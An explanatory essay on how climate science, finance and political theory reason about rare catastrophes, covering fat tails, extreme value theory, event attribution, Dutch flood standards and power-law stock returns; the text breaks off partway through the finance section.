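# Extreme events and the limits of prediction: how climate science, finance and political theory reason about rare catastrophes

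## Fat tails, thin tails and why averages mislead

A tail event is an outcome far from the usual range of a quantity, such as a record flood, a market crash, a pandemic or a world war. The name comes from the curve that shows how often each value of a quantity occurs, with a hump where most values lie and a tail at either end. Tail events are hard to plan for because historical records contain few or none of them, yet how high a levee should be or how much capital a bank needs depends on them. Climate scientists, financial risk managers, economists, political theorists and forecasters have developed ways of reasoning about such events, and they disagree about how much anyone can know in advance. Much of the disagreement is about a few points of statistics, particularly how averages behave.

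### Heights, cities and wars

Human height is thin-tailed because extreme heights become negligibly rare so fast that no single person can dominate a total. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the physicist Newman compares the tallest and shortest men in the Guinness Book of Records, at 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. If the tallest man joined a thousand men of 180 cm, the group's average height would rise by less than a millimetre.

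City populations behave differently. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million inhabitants and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. Newman's list of such quantities also includes the size of wars, measured in battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries that fought. If a historian had averaged the death tolls of all known wars in 1938, adding the Second World War would have changed the average drastically. A quantity is fat-tailed when its largest observations can dominate the total. Losses from European floods, storms and extreme temperatures show the same pattern. In *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025) examined 4,055 observations from 1980 to 2023 and found that the top 5% of losses made up 64% of the total, while the bottom 75% made up 7%.

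In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Nassim Taleb (2020) illustrates the difference between thin and fat tails with two examples. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall. If they have a combined wealth of $36 million, it is much more likely that one person has nearly all of it than that each has $18 million.

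The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails. The chance of a value more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean is 0.00135. The chance of two such values in a row is about 1.8 in a million, nearly two thousand times the chance of a single value more than six standard deviations above the mean, which is about one in a billion. A large total is therefore much more likely to come from several moderately bad draws than from one extreme draw. Under fat tails, a large total tends to come from one extreme draw instead.

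### The tail exponent

The survival function of a quantity X is the probability that X exceeds a given size x. For a power law it has the form

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α, for x at or above L,

where L is the smallest value to which the law applies and α (alpha) is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. In an example of Taleb's, one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million and one in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each doubling divides the number by four, so α is 2, and one person in 64,000 has more than $32 million. On the bell curve, by contrast, going from three standard deviations to six divides the probability by more than a million. A smaller α means a slower decline and a fatter tail.

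Real data seldom follow the formula over their whole range. Many follow it only above some size, and the strict definition of a fat tail allows for this. *Forecasting*, a long review of forecasting methods by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), multiplies the power of x by a factor that changes so slowly that it stops mattering far out in the tail. The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, is an intermediate case. It has a finite mean and variance, but Taleb points out that it looks thin-tailed when its variance is low and very fat-tailed when its variance is high.

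Some authors quote the exponent of the survival function, called the tail exponent, or α. Others quote the exponent of the density, the curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval. The density exponent is larger by 1, and confusing the two leads to mistakes. For example, *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) reports a density exponent of 2.36 for city sizes, so the tail exponent is 1.36.

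A power law has a finite mean only if α is above 1. The mean can be split into contributions from size classes that double (L to 2L, 2L to 4L, and so on). Values in each class are twice as large as those in the class below and 2^α times as rare, so the class contributes 2/2^α times as much. If α is above 1, the contributions shrink by a constant factor and add up to a finite number. If α is 1, every class contributes the same amount, and if α is below 1, the contributions grow. Since there is no last class, the sum is infinite in both cases. The variance depends on squared values, which quadruple with each doubling, so by the same argument it is finite only if α is above 2.

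| Tail exponent | Mean | Variance | Average of a growing sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α at or below 1 | infinite | infinite | never settles |
| α above 1, up to 2 | finite | infinite | settles, often extremely slowly |
| α above 2 | finite | finite | settles at the usual rate in the end, though still slowly when α is little more than 2 |

The middle row is a common case. Newman puts most power laws found in nature at density exponents between 2 and 3, which means tail exponents between 1 and 2. A sample of such a quantity still has a standard deviation, but that figure describes little beyond the sample. For example, the city sizes above have a sample standard deviation of about 411,000 people, well above the sample mean, but their fitted exponent, taken literally, implies no finite variance.

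A curve fitted to data such as war deaths can have an infinite mean, even though the true mean must be finite because no war can kill more people than are alive. In practice, this means that over the range of sizes seen so far, the average jumps whenever a new record is set.

### Why the average takes so long to settle

The law of large numbers justifies using a sample average to estimate a mean. If the draws are independent, come from one distribution and have a finite mean, their average approaches that mean as the number of draws grows. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and fat tails can make convergence slow.

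When the variance is finite, the typical error of the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times the data. For a power law with α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of observations raised to the power −(1 − 1/α). Halving it takes eight times the data at α = 1.5 and 2,048 times the data at α = 1.1. For most catastrophes, collecting 2,048 times the data would take longer than recorded history. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that a million observations of a fat-tailed quantity can be worth as little as one observation of a well-behaved quantity. For a land distribution in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, Taleb calculates that hundreds of billions of observations are required.

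The sample mean is also more likely to be too low than too high. Rare, huge values pull up the true mean of a one-sided power law, and a short sample will probably contain none of them. Taleb calculates that 92% of observations from that same land distribution fall below the true mean. Most short records of a fat-tailed loss therefore understate the average loss, and the few that include a catastrophe greatly overstate it.

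Instead of averaging the observations, an analyst can calculate the mean of a pure power law as αL/(α − 1), after estimating α from all the observations above L. Taleb recommends this method because the estimate of α takes account of large values that have not yet occurred, and it does work better than the raw average. But the result is sensitive to small errors in α when α is close to 1. The formula gives 3L at α = 1.5, 6L at 1.2 and 11L at 1.1. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of observations, so with a hundred observations and a true exponent of 1.1 it is 0.11. An estimate one standard error too low puts α below 1, which makes the calculated mean infinite instead of 11L.

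The fitting method also matters. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with a tail exponent of exactly 1.5, then fitted a straight line to their histogram on logarithmic axes, which is still a common way to measure a power law. The line gave an exponent of 1.26, with a claimed error of 0.02. A maximum likelihood formula, which finds the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave 1.500 with an error of 0.002. An exponent of 1.26 implies a mean more than 50% higher than the true one, even though the data were known to follow a power law exactly.

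### Return periods

Engineers and insurers often describe the tail by a return period, the inverse of the yearly probability of exceeding a given size. A 100-year flood is one that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. Such floods don't follow a schedule. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, works through the case of a house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain with a 30-year mortgage. The chance of avoiding such a flood is 0.99 in any one year and 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or 0.74, over thirty years. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood during the mortgage. Over a century the chance is 63%, so roughly one century in three passes without one.

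In a thousand years of data, one would expect about ten 100-year floods at irregular intervals, some of 15 years or less and others of more than 150. In the 98-year record for the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years. The USGS now encourages people to replace "100-year flood" with the clumsier term "1-percent annual exceedance probability", which is harder to misread.

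A return period is also an estimate, and its uncertainty can be wide. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the 90% interval for the 100-year flood runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet of water per second. The upper figure is about 50% higher than the lower, a difference of a little over two feet in water level.

### Two models of the largest observations

A town that wants protection against a 1,000-year flood may have only a century of measurements. If it estimates probabilities by counting past floods, it will assign zero probability to anything worse than the highest flood on record. Taleb notes that the record flood was itself worse than every flood before it, so the same method would have assigned it zero probability too. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, addresses this problem by modeling the largest observations separately from the rest and extrapolating beyond them.

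Its older model uses block maxima. The analyst cuts the record into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the largest value in each. A theorem that *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization for blocking in extreme value analysis* (2025) traces to Fisher and Tippett in 1928 does for maxima roughly what the bell curve does for sums. If the maxima of longer and longer blocks, suitably rescaled, approach any fixed distribution at all (other than a single point), it belongs to one family, the generalized extreme value distribution:

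G(x) = exp{ −[1 + γ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/γ) }.

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and γ the shape (often written ξ). The analyst needs to know only these three numbers, not the full distribution of floods.

But the theorem describes a limit, and real blocks are finite. *How long should a block be?* (2026) points out that an analyst with n years of daily data can choose to fit the model to n yearly maxima, 4n seasonal ones or 12n monthly ones. Shorter blocks give more maxima but are further from the limit, and the estimated shape changes with the block length.

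Keeping one value per year also wastes information when a bad year brings two great floods. The peaks-over-threshold model keeps every observation above a high threshold and describes the excess z, the amount by which each one exceeds it. For a wide class of quantities, as the threshold rises, the excesses approach the generalized Pareto distribution, whose survival function is

P(excess > z) = (1 + γz/σ)^(−1/γ).

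The shape γ is the same as in the block model, but the scale σ differs. The analyst has to choose the threshold, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low threshold includes ordinary observations that carry no information about extremes, while a high one leaves too few points to fit.

Almost everything depends on the shape parameter. A negative γ means that the quantity has a finite upper limit. At zero the tail is exponential and has no limit, but each further step up is rarer by a constant factor. A positive γ means a power law with tail exponent α = 1/γ. To see how much this matters, suppose that a country's worst storm loss of the year passes some threshold one year in ten, and that σ is €1 billion. The model then gives these losses above the threshold:

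| Shape γ | Tail | 100-year loss | 10,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | upper limit at €5 billion | €1.8 billion | €3.7 billion |
| 0 | exponential | €2.3 billion | €6.9 billion |
| 0.5 | power law, α = 2 | €4.3 billion | €61 billion |

At the 100-year level, the three curves give answers that differ by a factor of little more than two, and a few decades of data might not be enough to distinguish the curves. At the 10,000-year level, the answers differ by a factor of sixteen. Extreme value theory constrains extrapolation by narrowing the possible tails to one family. Researchers still have to use data to choose a member of that family, and data are scarcest for the most extreme events, where the choice matters.

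### Few data, wrong models and changing processes

A tail estimate can fail because the record is short, because the model is wrong, or because the process that produced the record has changed. Each problem needs a different remedy.

A short record is the easiest of these problems to deal with. Statisticians can quantify the uncertainty it causes, as the interval for the Big Piney River shows, and more years of measurement will reduce that uncertainty. Petropoulos and colleagues split a forecast's expected squared error into noise that no one can remove, variance from estimating the model's parameters, and the square of the bias, which comes mainly from using a model of the wrong form. A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias, and may only make an analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

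A model's errors are especially hard to detect in the tail, because a fat-tailed quantity can look thin-tailed for years. Taleb stresses that a single enormous observation can rule out thin tails, but no number of quiet years can establish them. His example is the Argentine stock market, where the fall on 12 August 2019 alone made the estimated tail visibly fatter, a larger change than any long calm stretch could have made in the other direction.

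The third failure occurs when a process is not stationary, meaning that its probabilities change over time. *Extreme value distribution for gamma-ray-burst prompt data* (2025), which applies the block model to bursts of radiation from space, calls stationarity a crucial assumption of extreme value analysis. This assumption often fails for rivers. Paving a valley sends rain into the river faster, a new reservoir holds water back, and the climate shifts. The USGS warns that the size of a 100-year flood may therefore change. Old measurements can then mislead, and a long record may give a worse estimate than a short recent one.

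Analysts can let the model change with time. Pacifici and colleagues do this for European losses by letting the frequency of extremes vary over the years while keeping the shape of the tail constant. This helps with changes already visible in the data but does not protect against a break that has yet to happen. Petropoulos and colleagues name such unanticipated shifts as one of the two main causes of systematic forecast failure, along with misjudging the starting conditions. They add that even perfect knowledge of the process that generated the past may not be enough after a financial crisis or a pandemic.

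### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew what became economics' standard distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations where people know the probabilities, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long series of similar cases, as with a fire insurer's houses. By "uncertainty" he meant situations too unusual for either method, where people have only their judgement.

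Statisticians usually divide uncertainty differently from Knight. Pacifici and colleagues, for example, separate aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of future events, from estimation uncertainty, which comes from inferring the tail from limited data. Their method expresses both as probabilities, so both are closer to what Knight called risk, as long as the model holds. Knightian uncertainty begins when someone doubts the model and has no list of alternatives to it.

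Many decision theorists deny that this leaves people without probabilities. A person's choices between bets on a singular event reveal a degree of belief in it, which can be treated like any other probability. The statistical version of this reply is to average several models, weighting each by its credibility. But as Petropoulos and colleagues note, the standard form of such averaging assumes that the true process is among the models being averaged. That may be close enough to true for a river with a century of measurements, but it is hard to justify for a new technology or pathogen. A subjective probability is always available, but it may carry very little information about the size of the worst case.

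People who work on catastrophes disagree about how far a record of past events can support an estimate of the tail, and about what to do when it cannot. Climate scientists mostly try to improve the estimate by fitting extreme value models and letting them change with the climate. Banks and insurers also estimate, then hold capital against the result or cap what they can be made to pay. Taleb considers such estimates least reliable where they matter most, and would limit exposure to harm instead of forecasting it. The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus disagreed over whether fat-tailed climate damage overwhelms ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Political theorists who defend a precautionary principle ask when a government may act against a grave harm whose probability nobody has established, and who should have the authority to decide. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run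 large forecasting tournaments, holds that people can learn to put useful probabilities on well-defined events. Taleb objects that knowing the probability of an event is of little use in estimating a loss without knowing the event's size. Human extinction is hard for all these approaches because nobody could ever have a record of it.

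## How climate science estimates extremes it has not yet seen

The probability of rare extremes is easier to estimate for weather than for wars or financial crashes, which nobody can model as well. The physical laws that govern the climate stay the same as it changes, and forecasters test their models of those laws against the real atmosphere every day. Climate scientists can therefore check whether a curve fitted to past extremes is consistent with the physical processes that produced them. They can also simulate thousands of years of weather that could have happened but did not.

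### Fitting a curve that moves with the climate

The block model describes yearly maxima with a location μ, a scale σ and a shape γ. Warming changes at least the location, so analysts let it depend on global temperature. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, describe how World Weather Attribution, a group that often analyses extreme events within weeks, does this. For heat, the analyst pairs the hottest day of each year at a station with the global mean temperature T, smoothed over four years to dampen the effect of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. The location then follows

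μ = μ₀ + βT,

while σ and γ stay constant. The whole curve slides upwards as the world warms, without changing its shape. The analyst estimates μ₀, β, σ and γ together by maximum likelihood.

Suppose that the fit gives σ = 2 °C, γ = −0.2 and β = 2.5, so that the hottest day warms by 2.5 °C for each degree of global warming. If μ was 32 °C in 1900 and the world has since warmed by 1.2 °C, μ is now 35 °C. A negative γ implies an upper limit B = μ − σ/γ, which was 42 °C in 1900 and is 45 °C today. The probability that a year's hottest day exceeds x is

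p = 1 − exp{ −[(B − x)/(B − μ)]^(−1/γ) }.

For a temperature of 40 °C in today's climate, the bracketed term is 5/10 and the exponent is 5, which gives an annual probability of 3.1% and a return period of 33 years. In the climate of 1900, the bracketed term was 2/10 and the return period was about 3,100 years.

| Hottest day | Return period in 1900 | Return period today | Today's probability divided by that of 1900 |
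|---|---|---|---|
| 37 °C | 33 years | 3.6 years | 9 |
| 40 °C | 3,100 years | 33 years | 96 |
| 43 °C | above the limit | 3,100 years | infinite |

The analyst estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing years at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as long as the original, and then fitting the model again. The analyst does this about a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Much of its width comes from uncertainty in γ, because a century of yearly maxima is barely enough to distinguish a value of −0.15 from one of −0.3. In the example, if nothing else changed, the return period of 40 °C today would be 23 years with γ at −0.15 and 102 years with γ at −0.3.

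In De Bilt in the Netherlands, the hottest day of 2018 had a mean temperature of 29.7 °C, which broke the record by 1.6 °C. Philip and colleagues fitted a distribution to the years 1901 to 2017 and estimated a return period of very roughly 300 years. The 95% interval starts at 30 years and has no useful upper end, because a refit that puts the highest possible temperature just above 29.7 °C makes the event almost infinitely rare. The fitted upper limit for 1900 was far below 29.7 °C, so the fit implies that such a day was impossible then. Philip and colleagues prefer to call it extremely unlikely, since the result depends on the assumptions of the fit.

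The researchers left 2018 out of the data. Analysts study a heatwave because it was extreme, so including it would exaggerate the trend. But leaving it out discards information about the tail of the distribution, so the researchers also rejected any fit that made the event impossible in the present climate.

Return periods from a non-stationary model apply to the climate of a particular year. *Modeling Non-Stationary Temperature Maxima Based on Extremal Dependence Changing with Event Magnitude* (2020) reports that, at one station, the 2019 maximum was roughly a 100-year event in the climate of 1975 and a 10-year event in that of 2018. An engineer who used the 1975 figure in 2018 would have underestimated the yearly chance of such a temperature by a factor of about ten.

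### Why heat has a limit and rain usually does not

The negative γ has a physical explanation. Sunlight supplies a limited amount of energy, and a hotter surface radiates more of it away. Very hot air near the ground also becomes buoyant, rises and mixes with cooler air above. Both kinds of heat loss increase as the temperature rises, so each further degree becomes harder to reach.

Heavy rain is less tightly limited. A storm can draw in moisture from an area much larger than the one it rains on, and condensing vapour releases heat that strengthens the updraught, which draws in more moisture. Fits to rainfall therefore usually give a γ at or slightly above zero, which means the fitted distribution has no upper limit. Some physical maximum must exist, but it is too far above recorded rainfall to show in the data.

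Rain also needs a different trend. Warmer air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree, so analysts multiply both μ and σ by a factor that grows exponentially with global temperature. All extremes then increase by the same percentage instead of the same number of millimetres. Philip and colleagues describe such a fit for the three-day rainfall that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016. It pooled 19 stations with at least 80 years of data each, equivalent to about eight independent stations because neighbouring gauges record the same storms. The return period was about 500 years, with an uncertainty interval of 360 to 1,400 years. Since 1900, such rainfall had become 17% more intense and 2.8 times as probable.

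Those two numbers also indicate how fat the tail is. If rainfall followed a pure power law in this range, a 17% increase in size would multiply the probability by 1.17^α, so a factor of 2.8 would imply a tail exponent α of about 6.6. These fits put no upper limit on rainfall, but an exponent that high makes it much easier to estimate than quantities with exponents between 1 and 2.

Losses from weather are harder to bound than the weather itself. A heatwave's temperature is limited, but the damage depends on who and what is exposed. The worst single day in the European loss data of Pacifici and colleagues came during the German floods of July 2021 and cost about €35 billion. They estimate a 95% probability that the next loss at least as bad as the worst 1% on record would fall between €5 billion and €37 billion. Exposure can also change faster than the climate. Philip and colleagues note that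 heat deaths in Paris and Barcelona more than halved after the cities introduced heat plans following the summer of 2003. This is one reason they attribute temperatures and rainfall to climate change, but seldom deaths or financial losses.

### Adding climate models to the record

In *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure*, Werner, Cozian and colleagues (2026) combine observations with simulations to estimate future temperature extremes across mainland France, because station records alone can't show how hot a location will be in, say, 2080. They fit a time-varying extreme value model to the output of each of 28 climate models and use the spread of the results as a prior, a starting estimate with a stated uncertainty. They then use Bayes' theorem to update this prior with measured temperatures. This gives a thousand plausible curves for each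 year and grid cell, from which they read off an estimate and its uncertainty.

Under a high-emission scenario, the median temperature of the year's hottest day at one power station rises from about 33 °C in the twentieth century to about 42 °C by the end of the twenty-first. The upper limit on temperature there rises from about 44 °C to about 52 °C. In south-west France, the limit reaches 57 °C by 2080, also under a high-emission scenario. Werner and colleagues warn that France's official reference for climate adaptation may understate maximum temperatures by up to 8 °C.

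They use the upper limit as the worst case because return periods become ambiguous when the climate keeps changing. But they acknowledge that the limit is the least certain part of the fit. In the example above, changing γ from −0.2 to −0.15 raises the limit by 3.3 °C. The limit is a property of the fitted curve, and no physical law prevents a heatwave from exceeding it. Temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of North America exceeded such limits in 2021.

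The assumption that the curve keeps its width may also be wrong. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) lets both location and scale (σ) change with global temperature and shares information between neighbouring places. In the region it examines, the hottest days become hotter with warming but appear to vary less from year to year. If so, a fit with constant σ would overstate how fast the most extreme days are warming there.

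### Simulated weather as a longer record

The UNSEEN method (Unprecedented Simulated Extremes using Ensembles) estimates how often extremes occur from weather centres' archives of past seasonal forecasts. Each forecast contains many simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the simulations diverge within weeks, and each then represents a season that could have occurred in the present climate. The analyst discards the first weeks of each simulation, combines the rest into one long record, and checks that ordinary and moderately extreme weather in the model matches observations. The analyst then counts how often the simulations exceed a chosen threshold.

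Vikki Thompson and her colleagues used simulations to get a hundred times as much rainfall data as observations provide. *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*, a summary of the research by the Met Office, the British weather service, reports that they found a 7% chance of record monthly rainfall in south-east England in any given winter, and a 34% chance that at least one region of England and Wales would break its record.

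Simulation matters most for very long return periods. Tide gauges on the Dutch coast cover less than 150 years, and fitting a curve directly to the record at Hoek van Holland gives a 95% interval about two metres wide for the 10,000-year water level. When Dutch researchers first replaced the record with about 1,500 simulated years, the statistical uncertainty of the 10,000-year surge shrank by a factor of four. They found no sign that the most extreme surges had different physical causes from the observed ones. But the Dutch weather service KNMI later used 7,780 simulated years and found that low-pressure systems arriving one after another can interact and raise the sea considerably higher than a single one can. A curve fitted mostly to surges from single storms may therefore give the wrong level for the rarest floods.

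Simulating more years does not correct a model's bias. If a model makes storms too weak, ten thousand simulated years will give a precise but wrong estimate. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) adds that forecast archives contain only a limited sample of ocean conditions and cannot represent future climates. Correcting a model's bias can also create physically unrealistic extremes.

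Old weather records provide an independent check on climate simulations. In Oxford, where measurements go back to 1767, September 2024 was the wettest month in over 200 years, but September 1774 was about 15% wetter. Kelder and colleagues note that other rainfall measurements, diaries and reports of floods support the 1774 figure. If a simulation of the region's climate never produced such a month, that would be a reason to doubt the simulation.

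Machine learning has greatly reduced the computing needed to produce very large ensembles. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026), a very large ensemble lowered the share of that summer's heat extremes that the simulations missed from 5.8% to 0.6%. The ensemble then serves as a reference for testing small ensembles that researchers extrapolate with extreme value theory. This is good evidence, but it covers only one summer, and Kelder and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how well such models extrapolate to events outside their training data, which are the events that matter here.

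### Making a bad event worse

Most simulations in a large ensemble contain ordinary weather, so using one to study the worst heatwaves wastes computing time. Ensemble boosting instead starts from an extreme event in an existing simulation. Researchers go back to a point days or weeks before the event's peak, change the humidity of the air by amounts as small as a computer's rounding errors, and run the model again many times. Some of the new runs produce a more extreme event than the original.

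*A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses a set of boosted heatwaves around Paris. Researchers took three simulated heatwaves, restarted each at 12 dates between 4 and 15 days before its peak, and ran 100 variants from each date, producing 3,600 heatwaves. Because the runs began with weather already developing into an extreme, the share above 45 °C, for example, is not the yearly probability of reaching that temperature. Estimating the yearly probability also requires the probability of the starting conditions.

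*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025) replaces random changes with a directed search. Its climate model is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how each small change in the starting conditions would alter the final temperature. The search uses this to adjust those conditions step by step towards a hotter outcome. For the 2021 heatwave, it produced a version up to 3.7 °C hotter than the hottest of 75 ordinary simulations. The method gives a physically consistent worst case but does not estimate its probability.

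Climate scientists call such a case a storyline, meaning a plausible account of how a particular event could unfold and what would drive it. They can also construct one by simulating a past event again in a warmer climate. Kelder and colleagues apply several methods to Eindhoven, in the south of the Netherlands, where the record is 40.4 °C, set in July 2019. A storyline of the same heatwave in a world 2 °C warmer reaches 45 °C. Regional climate simulations reach 48 °C near the end of the century under very high emissions. These two figures describe different climates, but both are well above the local record.

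### From two climates to a probability ratio

Event attribution estimates how much climate change has altered the chance of an event. Analysts define a class of events, such as three-day rainfall at least as heavy as the total just recorded, and calculate its probability in the present climate (p₁) and in a climate without human emissions (p₀). The probability ratio is p₁/p₀. Analysts can estimate these probabilities from observations by evaluating the fitted curve at today's global temperature and at that of the late nineteenth century, as in the table above. They can also use climate models to compare simulations with and without human emissions.

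A probability ratio below 1 means that an event has become rarer. For the cold winter of 2013 in Peru, Philip and colleagues report a return period of 17 years and a ratio of 0.08, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.21. For heat, the ratio can be very large when an event lies close to the old upper limit, and it is then highly sensitive to the estimate of γ. The change in intensity is more stable. In the example fit, every hot extreme is 3 °C hotter than in 1900, whether the probability ratio is 9 or infinite.

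The estimated return period also depends on how the event is defined. An analyst who chooses the area and number of days that make a storm look most unusual will find a very long return period. World Weather Attribution tries to choose definitions that match the damage, and it selects events by their impact rather than by the result it expects.

In *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023) tested the observational part of this method on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate, in which greenhouse gases did not change. The fit showed Australian heat extremes rising strongly with global temperature, even though the simulation included no human influence. El Niño warms the whole planet slightly and Australia's hottest days much more, so the two rise together without any long-term warming. Showing that extremes rise with global temperature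 is therefore not enough to prove that people caused the rise. They also found too few observations for any meaningful attribution of a drought in Madagascar.

This criticism applies to one step of the method. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that World Weather Attribution also requires evidence from climate models before it attributes an event, and their own test uses a single model. Philip and colleagues start with many models, reject those that cannot reproduce the kind of extreme being studied, and combine the rest with observations. Attribution is most convincing where the observations, simulations and physics agree, as they usually do for heat. It is much weaker for droughts in places with few measurements.

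### Storylines or probabilities

Philip and colleagues prefer probabilities for routine attribution. They object that a storyline is hard to define robustly, because no model can reproduce a particular event exactly and the event will not recur. A storyline also does not show how often similar extremes will happen. Holding the winds fixed and changing only the temperature can also bias the result. The observed conditions were close to ideal for producing the extreme, so almost any change, whether warming or cooling, may weaken it. To detect this bias, they recommend simulating a warmer climate as well as a cooler one. If the event is weaker in both, the comparison is unreliable.

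Supporters of storylines reply that a probability ratio has to account for how warming changes the paths of storms, which scientists understand much less well than how it adds heat and moisture to the air. If an analysis combines both effects, uncertainty about the winds can hide a well-understood increase in rainfall. A storyline holds the winds fixed and estimates how much wetter a particular storm was because the air was warmer. Philip and colleagues accept part of this point, warning that the absence of a significant trend does not show that climate change had no effect. But for some storms, the probabilistic method can then provide little information.

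Kelder and colleagues also argue that storylines are practical, because people respond more readily to a memorable event than to a range of probabilities. When late floods struck Nepal in October 2021, some people at first disbelieved the warnings because they thought the flood season was over. A storyline can prepare a hospital or an emergency service for such a case, but it can't be used to set an insurance premium, and Kelder and colleagues concede that some schemes for financing disaster relief require probabilities. A storyline also covers only one event, and the next disaster may be one that nobody described.

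Philip and colleagues report that Elisabeth Lloyd and Naomi Oreskes consider the methods complementary and would choose between them according to the question. This resolves most of the dispute, because planners need a probability, even an uncertain one, to decide how much to spend on protection, but can test an evacuation plan without one.

### How the Dutch turned probabilities into dikes

In February 1953, a storm surge flooded the south-west of the Netherlands, killed about 1,800 people and cost roughly 10% of the country's gross domestic product. The government's advisers, the Delta Committee, then calculated how high the dikes should be for Central Holland, the area with the most people and property. The committee compared the cost of raising the dikes with the expected damage avoided, and arrived at a standard of 1 in 10,000 per year. Areas with fewer people and less property received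 lower standards, down to 1 in 1,250.

These standards specified the water levels a dike had to withstand. But a dike can fail before water flows over it. In a process called piping, water seeps underneath and washes soil away until the dike collapses. Dutch Water Sector, a trade publication, reports that the risk of flooding from high water alone had come to seem small compared with that from failures of this kind. Since January 2017, the standards have therefore specified the probability of flooding from any cause for each section of dike.

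Under the basic requirement in the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*, nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly risk of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000 by 2050. How strong a dike must be therefore depends on how deadly a flood would be. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in an area, after accounting for evacuation, its probability must not exceed 1 in 1,000 per year. The standard is stricter where a flood could kill large groups, cause great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure.

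Each dike section also has an alert value, which gives the authorities time to act. In an example from Ruimtelijke Adaptatie, a Dutch information service on climate adaptation, preparations can start once the flood probability reaches 1 in 3,000, and reinforcement has to begin before it reaches 1 in 1,000. The system assumes that dikes will weaken and that estimates will change. The estimates still depend on extrapolation, as the two-metre interval at Hoek van Holland shows, but officials can revise them as new measurements and simulations arrive.

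### Tipping points

All these methods assume that the future differs from the past only in ways the model already contains. That assumption fails at a tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system moves into a different state, often because the change reinforces itself. Possible examples are the retreat of the West Antarctic ice sheet and a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. Kelder and colleagues warn that the mechanisms behind extremes may change and produce "a different distribution altogether".

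A fit such as μ = μ₀ + βT extends the relationship found on one side of a tipping point to the other. The data contain no information about where the threshold lies, and the bootstrap interval does not account for the possibility of crossing it, because every refit resamples the same data and uses the same equation. UNSEEN has the same weakness, since its simulations represent the present climate. Long simulations of future climates can include a tipping point, but only if the model represents the relevant process and places the threshold correctly.

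Suppose that on the Dutch coast, the extreme water level is 70 cm higher for every tenfold reduction in probability. If the average sea level then rises by 70 cm, the old 10,000-year level becomes a 1,000-year level, even if storms do not change. Engineers can allow for a gradual rise, but if an ice sheet begins to retreat much faster, their estimate of the flood level may be badly wrong even though their estimate of the storm surge remains correct. Researchers can still construct a storyline of rapid ice loss and test the dikes against it, but they cannot estimate its probability from a century of tide measurements.

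## How finance and insurance measure and cap extreme losses

Banks and insurers have to estimate extreme losses to decide how much capital to hold. Capital is funding from a firm's owners that the firm does not have to repay, so it absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders suffer any. Even if a firm refuses to estimate its extreme losses, the amount of capital it holds reflects an assumption about how bad they can get. Market data also accumulate much faster than river data. A century of river levels contains a hundred yearly maxima, whereas the price of one share, recorded every five minutes, gives about 20,000 changes a year.

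### From cotton prices to the cubic law

Louis Bachelier's 1900 model treats price changes as independent draws from a normal distribution. In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, Mandelbrot (1963) replaced the normal distribution with a family he called stable Paretian. He had found far more large changes in long records of cotton prices than a normal distribution predicts, and the sample variance kept jumping as he added data. A distribution is stable if the sum of several independent draws has the same shape as a single draw, so monthly price changes look like daily ones on a larger scale. The normal distribution is a limiting case of the family. All the others have power-law tails with an exponent α below 2, and therefore infinite variance. Mandelbrot estimated that α was about 1.7 for cotton.

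Mandelbrot did not claim that all prices behave this way. In *The 1963 Model of Price Change*, he recalls deliberately using "certain" in the title of his 1963 paper to mean "not necessarily all". Mandelbrot (2001) lists cotton, some other commodities, some securities and some interest rates as the model's successes.

Changes in share prices have thinner tails than changes in cotton prices. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Nunes Amaral analysed about 40 million five-minute price changes for the 1,000 largest companies, taken from a database of every trade on three large US stock markets in 1994 and 1995. The tail exponent was 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses, over a range from two to a hundred standard deviations. In *Inverse cubic law of index fluctuation distribution in Indian markets*, Pan and Sinha also found an exponent of about 3 for both one-minute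 and daily changes.

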